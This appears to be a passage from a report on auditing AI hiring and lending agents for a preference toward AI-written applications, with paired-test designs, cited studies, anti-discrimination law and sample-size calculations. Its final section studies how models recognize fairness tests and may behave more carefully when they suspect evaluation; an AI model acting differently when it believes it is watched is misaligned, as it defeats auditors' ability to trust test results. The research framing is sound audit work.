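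Erlei and Meub found that the AI customers focused on price levels and paid little attention to the incentives behind them. Sales were also concentrated on fewer sellers than in comparable experiments with people. If many buyers use the same model, they would tend to make the same choice, so a slight preference for one kind of seller could move a large share of the business.

### A paired test of bids

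A purchasing department chooses in a more formal way than a shopper. It publishes its requirements, suppliers send bids, and an evaluator scores each bid on price, compliance, delivery terms and a written account of how the supplier would do the work. None of the experiments above tests an agent on this task, but Allouah and colleagues' method adapts to it easily. The auditor takes a past tender, invents suppliers and builds each bid from parts:

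| Part of the bid | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Price | Sets it at random, up to 10% above or below a reference price |
| Delivery terms | Picks one of three delivery dates at random |
| Compliance | Meets every requirement in most bids and misses one mandatory requirement in the rest |
| Prose | Uses the supplier's own text, a professional's rewrite or an AI's rewrite |
| Facts, length, layout and supplier's record | Keeps them the same across all versions of the prose |

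The professional and the AI should get the same list of facts, the same word limit and the same instruction to write a winning bid. The difference between their bids' scores then measures a preference for AI-written text more cleanly than the seller experiment could. The difference between the scores of the AI's rewrite and the supplier's own text measures how much a supplier would gain by using AI, which is useful but isn't evidence of favoritism. Experienced buyers should score the same texts blind, in case the AI is simply the better writer.

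Compliance belongs in a table that the auditor fills in, separate from the prose, so that the AI's rewrite cannot overstate it.

Formal scoring rules make the price equivalent easier to calculate, because the buyer has already decided how to weigh quality against price. Suppose a tender awards 40 of its 100 points for price, and each bidder receives 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price. Suppose also that the agent gives AI-written prose two extra points for quality. A bidder loses two points on price when it charges about 5.3% more than the lowest bidder, so if the lowest bid is $500,000, the AI-written bid could cost about $26,000 more and still tie. This calculation needs no estimate of the agent's sensitivity to price, as long as the formula determines the points for price and the agent does not.

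The bids that miss a mandatory requirement test for a mistake that would cost most firms more than a couple of extra points for quality. If the agent passes 2% of these bids when the prose is human and 9% when it is AI-written, the AI-written prose is causing the agent to overlook defects that should have disqualified the supplier.

To test whether the agent prefers suppliers run by AI, the auditor can vary only the line of the bid that names the contact, so that some bids list an account manager and others an AI sales agent. If the test includes negotiation, both contacts should send the same scripted replies after the same delay. Varying only the delay in other trials shows how much of an AI supplier's advantage comes from speed. The auditor should compare the agreed prices as well as the choice of supplier, as Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining experiment with people suggests.

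The product for sale may also be AI. A firm might ask its agent whether to hire a call center or subscribe to an AI support service, or which company's LLM to buy. To compare the call center with the AI service, the auditor can give them the same price and equivalent records of solved cases, then swap the records between them. To test whether an agent favors its own maker's LLM, the auditor can write four subscription plans and rotate the makers' names among them so that each name appears on every plan equally often.

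As with self-preference in cover letters, the auditor then has to compare the agent with agents built on other companies' models. If an agent built on an OpenAI model picks the plan labeled "OpenAI" 40% of the time and the other agents pick it 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference suggests that the agent favors its maker.

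## Tests of hiring systems in use

Xu et al. and Pagan et al. sent applications directly to an LLM. Employers usually buy products in which the LLM does only part of the work, and the other parts can strengthen or remove a preference for AI-written prose. A result for GPT-4o may therefore not hold for recruitment software that uses GPT-4o.

### What a product adds to the model

Some products hardly score the prose. Jobshop's *Instructions for Use* describes a CV scoring engine in which Claude Sonnet 4 extracts the candidate's skills and other software matches them to the role's requirements. A skill that is only similar in meaning to a requirement counts 20% less than an exact match, and the engine drops it if the similarity is below 0.60. Skill matching makes up 75% of the final score, so using the employer's exact term for a skill could help a candidate much more than a well-written summary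 would.

In *AI-Assisted CV Screening*, a prototype from the United Nations University, the LLM also extracts facts and ordinary code calculates the score. Any preference the LLM has for a writing style therefore doesn't directly affect the score, though unclear writing may still cause it to miss a skill. Employers can also remove information before it reaches the model. According to Forthstar's *Automated Screening Notice*, the company removes names, email addresses and photos, so a test that swaps names using the model alone could find a difference in treatment that Forthstar's candidates never face.

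The vendor also gives the model instructions that applicants don't see. Talenteria's recruitment software, which runs on OpenAI's models, used to score CVs by default on broad criteria such as skills and education. Talenteria (2026) told the campaign group Privacy International in a letter that the current version draws up specific criteria from each job description, and that some customers can choose which OpenAI model they use. Two employers with the same product can therefore have CVs scored by different models or on different criteria.

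Many systems turn the score into a decision. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a guide from the UK's data protection regulator, warns that a system may reject an application below a set score before any recruiter can review it. Suppose a CV's scores average 6.2 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the system rejects anything below 6. It will reject this CV in 34% of runs, or in 16% if AI wording adds 0.3 points. For a CV that averages 8, the same increase makes practically no difference. HR Avatar's *Test Results and Interview Guide* (2026), a sample report from a vendor of hiring tests, advises employers never to compare AI-generated scores with hard cut-offs, because the scores are not exactly repeatable.

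A recruiter may correct the software's mistakes or simply approve them. In its *Key findings* on automated recruitment, the ICO worries that some employers class a tool as decision support when it may be making the decisions. The evidence comes from employers who engaged voluntarily, according to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, so practice elsewhere could be worse. Human involvement can also change how well a tool works. For *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) added GPT-4 to an organization's screening of teachers. Full automation raised hiring success from roughly 15% to 26%, but the results differed when human evaluators used the same algorithm as an assistant.

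Products also change after a test. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month. By the time it replied to Privacy International's findings, it had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to the GPT-5 family.

### A test of two commercial platforms

Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the group's tests of two hiring platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, in January and February 2026. The group signed up for free trials as an employer and posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, using its own earlier job advertisements. Two staff members acted as the candidates. Each wrote a CV and submitted it once to each of the ten listings, then ten times to a single listing. Each then applied to the ten listings again with a CV written by ChatGPT.

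Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reports that both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, employers can set rules that sort candidates by score. The researchers chose to reject candidates who scored below 6, interview those between 6 and 9 and make offers to those above 9. The report found that Talenteria's scores for the same CV varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

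Both platforms also scored the ChatGPT CVs higher than the human ones. Privacy International calls this a systematic preference for AI-generated CVs, but the test compared only two pairs of CVs, for two people, which is too few to support that claim. Submitting the same CV ten times only helps to separate a real difference between those CVs from noise.

The larger problem is that the ChatGPT CVs differed from the human ones both in authorship and in how much of the job advertisement's language they repeated. The researchers gave ChatGPT the candidate's previous jobs and the entire advertisement, and asked for a CV "using the information from this posting". The human CVs were bare-bones accounts of education and work experience.

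Talenteria denies that it intentionally favors AI-written CVs, but concedes that one closely tailored to the job description may appear better aligned because it contains more matching terms. Pagan and colleagues' evaluators also rewarded similarity to the advertisement. In its *AI System Information*, the job platform Fuzu lists overlap with the employer's criteria among the main factors in its rankings. Keyword matching seems the more likely explanation, although a preference for AI prose could have contributed.

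The ChatGPT CVs also left out the names of the candidates' employers and universities, which the human CVs included. Most recruiters would count that against an applicant. Under either explanation, the result reflects badly on the platforms, because they scored the same candidate higher with a CV that echoed the advertisement than with one that named employers and universities a recruiter could check.

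Personnel Today reports on a larger test by Oriel Partners, a recruitment agency, which had ChatGPT enhance 100 real CVs for one role. A ChatGPT-based screening tool scored the enhanced versions significantly higher than the originals. But ChatGPT had added an average of 14 false claims per CV, so the higher scores could reflect better apparent qualifications rather than a preference for AI-written text.

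To separate keyword matching from a preference for AI prose, an auditor needs four versions of each CV, all with the same employers, universities, dates and skills. A person and an LLM each write one version without seeing the advertisement and another after reading it, following the same instructions. These invented scores show what each explanation predicts:

| Version | Platform matches keywords | Platform prefers AI prose |
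|---|---|---|
| Human, without the advertisement | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Human, tailored to the advertisement | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| AI, without the advertisement | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| AI, tailored to the advertisement | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Privacy International compared only the first and last rows, where the two explanations predict the same scores. Their predictions differ in the middle rows. If both explanations are partly right, the preference for AI prose can be measured as the score gap between AI and human versions whose writers had the same access to the advertisement.

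### Disparities that disappear in the total

An auditor who can get a vendor's records doesn't need to submit test applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used the records of pymetrics, a vendor that had screened about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Its models scored how applicants played a set of online games, so the study provides no evidence on whether software favors AI-written text, but it shows how much an audit's result can depend on how the auditor groups the data.

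US regulators look for adverse impact with the "four-fifths rule". If $s_g$ is the share of group $g$ that the employer selects and $s_{\max}$ is the share for the most selected group, the impact ratio is

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}$$

and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes.

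When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, however, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. These results include a correction for the false alarms expected when testing hundreds of positions. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would be 17.6%. The study probably missed some cases because about 60% of applicants had not stated their race.

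Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Such canceling probably explains little of what happened at pymetrics, because only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants. More likely, many positions with small gaps diluted the fewer positions with large ones.

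Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a PNAS study in which six LLMs wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the candidates' gender assigned at random. The average gender gap in screening scores was near zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. A screening agent could similarly favor AI-written applications for marketing jobs and mark them down for nursing jobs. An auditor should therefore publish the gap for each position as well as the average.

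When employers rely on one vendor, the same people can also be rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues made the same calculation for Kline and colleagues' experiment with 108 companies and found that the rate of complete rejection was about what independent decisions would produce.

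If a widely used screening product undervalued human prose, people who write without AI could face the same disadvantage at many employers. They could rewrite their CVs, which would make the problem easier to avoid than it was for pymetrics's applicants, whose game results stayed on file for 330 days.

### Who has to test

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 comes closest to a general duty to test hiring systems. An employer that relies on an automated tool to screen candidates in the city must have had an independent bias audit within the past year and must publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it doesn't have to cover AI-written applications.

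Bommasani and colleagues attribute the law's limited effect partly to employers' considerable discretion over whether it applies to them. They also object that the city's guidance appears to let an auditor pool a vendor's data from several employers. Pooling of this kind made the pymetrics disparities disappear.

The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, as well as software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Employers and lenders that use them will have to monitor how they work and assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV* (2026) reports that the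 date has slipped to December 2027. The delay also applies to credit systems, because they are on the same list in the Act.

The Act does not mention a preference for AI-written text. A supplier that looked seriously for errors and bias might well find such a preference, but it does not have to run a paired test.

US federal law doesn't require employers to audit their hiring software, but it does make them liable for discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits treating people differently because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In some cases, it also prohibits neutral practices that disadvantage one group (disparate impact). California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, give employers a reason to test, because evidence of anti-bias testing can help them defend themselves.

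### When AI use overlaps with a protected trait

None of these laws protects people based on whether they use AI, so an employer may generally prefer AI-written applications. This preference creates a legal risk when members of a protected group are less likely to use AI, because it then indirectly disadvantages them.

Let $a$ be the share of AI-written applications that a screening agent passes and $h$ the share of human-written ones. If a fraction $u_g$ of group $g$ applies with AI, and the groups are otherwise alike, the group's pass rate is

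$$s_g = h + u_g(a-h)$$

Suppose that 80% of one ethnic group and 30% of another apply with AI. If the agent passes 30% of AI-written applications and 20% of human-written ones, the groups' pass rates are 28% and 23%. The impact ratio is 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold. If the agent passes only 10% of human-written applications, the rates are 26% and 16%, and the ratio falls to 0.62. A large gap in access to AI may therefore not trigger the rule unless the agent also strongly prefers AI-written applications. But the rule is only a guideline, and a statistically significant gap can still support a claim when the ratio is above the threshold.

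The employer could defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. This defense might succeed for a copywriter whose job is to produce text with AI, but it would be hard to make for a forklift driver. A claimant could still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that disadvantages fewer people, such as software that scores a list of extracted qualifications.

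British law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify only if the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* warns that age, disability, religion or socio-economic status may leave applicants without access to technology or the skill to use it. Socio-economic status, unlike the other three, is not a protected trait in Britain, so someone who can't afford the best writing tool has no claim on that ground alone. Free chatbots also weaken the argument that cost puts such applicants at a disadvantage.

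An agent that marks down applications for declared AI use could disadvantage people by disability or national origin. Some people with dyslexia, and some who write in a second language, may rely on AI more than other applicants do.

US federal agencies are now unlikely to pursue disparate-impact claims, because Executive Order 14281 of 2025 tells them to give such enforcement low priority. But the order cannot repeal Title VII, and workers can still sue.

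The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits, but claims of indirect discrimination, known as disparate impact, have weaker legal support under it. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from the act's main regulation, which the bureau writes. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015.

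### Access and deception

An outsider who tests a live employer usually has to submit false applications, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did. Recruiters lose time on people who do not exist, and an invented candidate can take a real person's place on a shortlist. Software worsens both problems because an auditor can submit thousands of applications as easily as ten. Researchers can limit the harm by sending few applications to each employer and withdrawing promptly when one succeeds, but then they learn little about any single system.

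Privacy International largely avoided these problems by posting its own vacancies and using its own staff's CVs. It did not mislead any employers or take interviews from real applicants. As the employer, it could also see the scores, whereas applicants usually learn only the decision. But a trial account may not resemble a paying customer's system. Talenteria raised this objection and added that customers who use its screening questions typically receive guidance on setting them up.

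Terms of service can be another obstacle, since many platforms prohibit false profiles or automated submissions. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), researchers wanted to create fake employers and job seekers on hiring websites to test for discrimination. A federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled that breaking a website's terms in this way is not a crime under the main US computer-hacking law. But other courts need not follow that ruling, and a platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

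Auditors who cooperate with the vendor do not need to use deception. Under Bommasani and colleagues' agreement with pymetrics, the company could not edit or veto their research. The researchers could also have its models score a sample of past applicants for positions those people had never applied for. However, they fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, so they recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, under rules like the EU's for very large online platforms.

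Employers and lenders can test their own systems with the settings they use, but may hesitate to create evidence against themselves. US credit law partly addresses this. A lender that runs a special test of its compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can generally keep the results out of court if it corrects any likely violation it finds. A test that compared only AI-written and human-written applications would probably not qualify, because the act does not cover AI use. If the test also checked whether the agent's preference disadvantaged a protected group, the lender would have a better case for keeping the results confidential.

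## Designing a paired test of a lending agent

Most of the evidence on how LLMs treat borrowers comes from paired tests of race in mortgage lending. An auditor can reuse much of the design of these tests to study AI-written applications, which the tests did not cover.

### What LLM lenders respond to

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores. When the application included the applicant's race, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white ones and suggested interest rates about 0.35 percentage points higher. Varying the credit score as well makes it possible to express the approval gap in credit-score points. A 61-point rise in the score increased approvals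 by 4.3 percentage points, so a Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Across eight models available in April 2024, this difference averaged 52 points.

The measured bias depends heavily on how the file signals race. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank to 1.3 points when Bowen and colleagues used names instead of stating the race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) also used names, on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage files, and found no bias in the decisions of three open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave the same Llama model the percentage of minority residents in the neighborhood. Its denial rate was up to 20.6 points higher for files from minority neighborhoods than for the same files from white neighborhoods with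 similar incomes. These last two studies used different files and prompts, which could explain part of the difference. Still, both comparisons suggest that an explicit line in the file affects a decision more than a hint does. A line stating that an AI agent submitted the application might therefore affect decisions more than AI-written prose does.

Recent models do better, at least when the only signal is a name. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on sets of consumer credit files, résumés and emergency cases that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a gap that remained significant after statistical correction.

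LLMs have not generally replaced credit-scoring models. Tripathy and Buckmann note that LLMs usually predict worse from tables of figures and are strongest at extracting information from text. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists uses such as summarizing borrowers' narratives, spotting missing information and drafting credit memos. An LLM that prefers AI prose could therefore influence a loan by summarizing an AI-written application more favorably, even if a person makes the decision.

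Borrowers' written requests influenced lenders before LLMs existed. *How to Ask for a Favor* (2014) cites three studies in which the borrower's story affected the outcome on peer-to-peer lending sites. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Unlock Crowdfunding Success for Small Businesses* (2024) had ChatGPT-4 revise 500 fundraising appeals and estimated that this would raise their average chance of success from 33.2% to 45.1%. But the prompt included instructions to thank donors, explain the urgency and mention matching grants, so the content changed as well as the style. The estimate also came from a forecasting model, not from decisions by donors or an LLM lender.

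*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test of writing style, which used an LLM to make invented loan applications more or less formal. The formal version raised approvals by 3.3 points for Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 points for Gemma 3 27B. The study reports no significant effect for the other five models, though it may not have tested tone on all of them. In most cases where tone changed a Gemma model's decision, the model's explanation didn't mention tone, so an auditor can't rely on stated reasons to detect this preference. LLM writing is often more formal than a shop owner's, so AI-written applications could benefit from the same preference.

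No published experiment seems to have an LLM lender judge AI-written loan applications against human-written ones, or deal with borrowers' AI agents. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) has 15 LLM agents as borrowers, but its lender is a program that applies fixed collateral rules and so cannot favor anyone. The audit design below is meant to fill this gap, and all its results are invented.

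### Choosing the files

Suppose a lender's agent screens loan applications from small businesses. A laundry wants $60,000 for two new machines. Its file contains a table of figures, such as revenue, existing debt and years in business, and a narrative of about 250 words by the owner explaining what the loan is for and how the business will repay it. The audit changes the narrative but not the table.

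The auditor starts with 400 real past applications, so that the figures are plausible, and changes the names and other identifying details. The applications should date from before ChatGPT, so that the owners wrote the narratives without it. The auditor then has to update old dates and prices in every version.

The files should include some below the agent's approval line, some near it and some above it, because the quality of the files can create or hide a gap, a problem Heckman and Siegelman identified. To find the line, the auditor submits each table ten times without a narrative and adjusts the existing debt until the agent approves about half the time. The auditor can then add debt to move a file below the line or reduce it to move the file above. The narrative must not mention the debt, or it will contradict the table when the debt changes.

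If all the loan files in a test are too strong, the agent may approve them all, and its approvals will show no bias even if it has one. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, the smaller Llama 3 model approved every application, so its approvals could not differ by race, but it still suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. With GPT-4 Turbo, the approval gap was 8.5 points for applicants with average credit scores and 13.3 points for those with scores one standard deviation lower.

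### Writing the narratives

Each file needs four narratives:

- the applicant's own;
- a professional editor's revision of it;
- a revision by the model on which the lending agent runs;
- a revision by another company's model.

Each editor and both models should get the applicant's text, the same word limit and the same instruction to make the text clear and persuasive without adding or dropping facts. The auditor should hire several editors, because with only one, the audit would compare the models with that person rather than with human editors in general. A single pair of live testers shaped the results in Denver in much the same way.

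Two people who do not know who wrote each version then check it against a list of the applicant's claims, looking for any that are missing, added or strengthened. For example, if the laundry "hopes to sign" two hotels as customers, a revision must not say that it "serves" them. The auditor corrects any mismatch or removes all versions of that file.

Automatic checks help but are not enough. Arcuschin and colleagues used an LLM to check whether their rewrites changed anything besides the intended trait, and it rejected 42% of the traits they had planned to test. Some odd combinations still got through, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which describes a similar method for hiring software, also suggests that people review a sample of the LLM-generated variants.

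Every narrative appears in two files that differ in one field of the application form, which reads "Submitted by: applicant" in one file and "Submitted by: applicant's AI agent" in the other. That makes eight versions of each file, or 3,200 submissions in all. The auditor should also submit some files without the field.

Using all eight versions of every file prevents a mistake that Vohra and Ravikiran found in their own work. In a side experiment on prompt wording, their schedule happened to pair Black names with weaker résumés. One new wording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the effect almost disappeared when they compared ratings of the same résumés.

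### What each comparison answers

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Applicant's text and editor's text | How much does professional editing help? |
| Applicant's text and the other model's text | How much would this applicant gain by using AI? |
| Editor's text and the other model's text | Does the agent prefer AI prose to professional human prose? |
| The two models' texts, judged by two agents | Does either agent favor its own model's text? |
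| The same text with each "Submitted by" line | Does the agent treat borrowers' AI agents differently? |
| The effect of that line on human text and on AI text | Does AI prose change the reaction to an AI agent? |

The second row matters most to borrowers, but the third row is the main test of favoritism. Experienced loan officers should also judge the pairs in the third row, without knowing who wrote them, to check whether the AI version is simply better written.

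The fourth row needs a second lending agent, built on the other model, so that the auditor can apply the cross-evaluator contrast.

None of these comparisons can show whether borrowers who use AI repay their loans more reliably. A lender can study that in its own repayment records if it knows which borrowers used AI.

### One comparison in numbers

These invented results compare the editor's version with the other model's version, both labeled "Submitted by: applicant":

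| Files | Number | Approves both | Approves neither | Approves only AI version | Approves only human version | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the line | 100 | 8 | 84 | 6 | 2 | 4.0 points |
| Near the line | 140 | 62 | 36 | 29 | 13 | 11.4 points |
| Above the line | 160 | 150 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 2.5 points |
| All | 400 | 220 | 120 | 42 | 18 | 6.0 points |

The agent approves 262 of the AI versions (65.5%) and 238 of the human versions (59.5%). With $b = 42$ and $c = 18$, the standard error of the net gap is

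$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{400}\sqrt{60-\frac{24^2}{400}} = 0.019$$

or 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 9.7 points. McNemar's statistic is 24²/60 = 9.6, and chance would produce one that large only about once in 500 tries.

Suppose the auditor submits identical files twice and gets different decisions 12% of the time. At that rate, 48 of 400 files would get different decisions by chance, so about 48 of the 60 discordant pairs could be noise. This doesn't mean that AI prose affected only the other 12 files, because random differences should favor each version about equally often. If all 60 were random, they would split about 30 to 30, and a split as uneven as 42 to 18 would be very unlikely.

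A real preference can also leave the number of discordant pairs unchanged. Suppose an agent approves the human version of a borderline file in half its runs. If AI prose raises the chance of approval to 70%, the agent will approve only the AI version in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of pairs and only the human version in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. The decisions will differ in 50% of pairs, the same rate as for two identical copies of the human version. Across 120 such files, the expected counts are 42 pairs in which only the AI version is approved and 18 in which only the human version is. That imbalance would reflect a real preference for AI prose, even though all 60 disagreements involve files on which the agent's decision is unstable.

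The 6.0-point gap applies to this set of files, not to the lender's real applicants. If 30% of those applicants are below the line, 10% near it and 60% above it, the expected gap is 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 11.4 + 0.6 × 2.5, or about 3.8 points. The auditor should publish both figures.

The auditor can also express the preference as an equivalent reduction in debt, much as Bowen and colleagues used credit scores. Suppose that reducing the existing debt in these files by $5,000 raises approvals by 2 points. If approvals keep rising at that rate, a 6-point preference for AI prose helps an applicant as much as having $15,000 less debt.

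### How many files

The number of files depends on how large a gap the auditor wants to detect and how often the two versions get different decisions. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{g^2}$$

where $d$ is the discordant share and $g$ is the net gap, both written as fractions.

| Discordant share | To detect 6 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 1 point |
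|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 files | 870 files | 7,900 files |
| 15% | 330 files | 1,300 files | 11,800 files |
| 30% | 650 files | 2,600 files | 23,600 files |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many files, while doubling the discordant share doubles the number required. A pilot of perhaps 100 files gives a rough estimate of the discordant share before the auditor pays for the rest.

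A test needs far fewer files if the agent rarely decides differently within a pair. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test, Gemma 3 12B did so in only 22 of 1,500 pairs (1.5%). It approved only the file with the white name in 12 of those pairs and only the file with the Black name in 10. With so few split decisions, the test had a good chance of detecting a gap in approval rates as small as 1 percentage point.

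Submitting the same files again is cheaper than preparing new ones, but it reduces only one kind of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from a model answering one question differently each time from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces the first and leaves the second. For a loan audit with $n$ files and $k$ runs of each version, the standard error is

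$$\sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{files}} + v_{\text{runs}}/k}{n}}$$

In the example, the total variance for one run is about 0.146. Based on the 12% disagreement between identical files, $v_{\text{runs}}$ is roughly 0.12. The remaining 0.026 is $v_{\text{files}}$, which measures how much the preference really differs between files.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 400 files, one run | 1.9 points |
| 400 files, ten runs | 1.0 points |
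| 400 files, unlimited runs | 0.8 points |
| 4,000 files, one run | 0.6 points |

Running 400 files ten times takes as many submissions as running 4,000 files once but gives a less precise estimate, and no number of extra runs can match the precision gained from new files. Reruns are still worthwhile when the agent is noisy because, unlike new files, they need no new work from the editors. Wang found that in paired comparisons of LLMs on benchmarks, variation in a model's answers to the same question usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions.

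A test can include many submissions but only a few distinct files. Vohra and Ravikiran made more than 40,000 requests, but their main data had only 12 base files in each field, which they acknowledge limits how far their results apply to other files. An auditor who reruns files should have the model write a new revision each time, since any one revision may be unusually good or bad.

An auditor who finds no gap needs to know whether the audit could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting gaps in the data. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. A loan auditor can do the same with an extra set of files in which the AI version also has slightly less debt, enough to raise approvals by about 6 points. If the analysis misses that difference, finding no preference in the other files is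 only weak evidence that the agent has none.

### Prompts, random variation and updates

The wording of the lender's prompt can create or remove a bias. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the racial gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60%. A prompt that cited fair-lending law worked less well. Agarwal and colleagues tried three longer anti-bias instructions on four small open models and found no consistent improvement, and some instructions made the gap larger.

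An auditor should use the lender's own prompt, then repeat part of the test with two or three paraphrases written in advance. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) has suitable examples. One casts the model as a financial expert and another as a loan assessor, but both ask the same question. The auditor must test each paraphrase on the same files, or a difference between the files could look like an effect of the wording. If the lender tries to fix a preference by telling the agent to ignore writing style, the auditor should test the new prompt too.

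Many experiments set an LLM's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. This makes its answers more stable, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that they can still vary. The auditor should resubmit some identical files throughout the test and report how often the decisions change. The auditor should also run all eight versions in random order over the same period, so that a temporary fault or change in the service does not affect only one of them.

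Vohra and Ravikiran cite research in which the direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer models. The auditor should therefore record the model version, prompt and settings, and keep perhaps 100 pairs for repeat testing. The lender can run these pairs after every update and repeat the whole audit if the gap changes by more than chance would explain. It should keep the pairs private so that they don't end up in a model's training data.

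### When there are many comparisons

Eight versions of a file allow 28 pairwise comparisons. If the agent had no preferences, about one of the 28 would still be significant at the 5% level. Testing each band of files and each outcome separately would produce more false alarms.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's lending results, the models rated credit files with Black names 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale than files with white names (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074). This was one of 36 comparisons, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It would have counted as evidence of a small preference for Black applicants if it had been the only comparison in the study.

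Before collecting data, the auditor should name one main comparison, preferably the editor's text against the other model's, and correct the rest for multiple comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so five planned comparisons give a threshold of 1%. The worked example passes, since chance would produce its result 0.195% of the time. If the auditor had picked that comparison after looking through all 28, the threshold would be 0.179%, and the same result would narrowly fail.

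### Scores, terms and reasons

An agent's score can change without changing its decision. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. A lender that ranks applicants or sets interest rates from such scores would treat two such versions of an application differently, even though an audit of yes-or-no decisions would show no gap.

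The same score can also correspond to acceptance by one model and rejection by another. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's acceptances from its rejections ranged from 53 to 73 across models. A two-point gap may therefore matter more for one agent than for another. The auditor can use each lender's own cut-off to convert scores into decisions, and report the gap in scores as well.

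A paired test should compare loan terms as closely as approvals. Bowen and colleagues found racial gaps in interest rates for all eight models, including some with little or no gap in approvals. A lending agent may also offer a smaller loan, ask for more documents or pass the file to a person. The test should count a failure to answer as an outcome too. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for almost every white applicant but only 74% of Black applicants, so dropping the unanswered files would have hidden a difference in treatment.

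Even when the agent denies both versions, it may give different reasons. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Mistral-7B had almost no racial gap in denials, but it usually listed more reasons when the same applicant came from a minority neighborhood. Extra reasons give a rejected borrower more to fix before applying again. In the worked example, the auditor should compare the reasons for the 120 files that the agent denied in both versions. If the agent cites "unverifiable information" more often for the editor's text, it treats the same facts as less reliable when a person writes them up.

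### Whether the agent notices the test

An agent that recognizes a fairness test may behave more carefully than it does with real customers. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of an application that differed only in the name. The models ranked all four copies equally every time, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. Equal ranks and such descriptions were just as common when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The models may therefore have ranked the copies equally because the content was identical, not because they were cautious about race. Either way, such a test can't show how the models treat applicants who differ.

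The measured rate at which models recognize a fairness test depends heavily on how the auditor asks them. For sets that mixed stronger and weaker applicants, the models called the request a fairness test in 2% of cases when they answered in their own words, and in 70% when they chose from a list that included that answer. They also chose it for 74% of sets in which race did not vary, so seeing the answer on the list seems to have prompted them to choose it.

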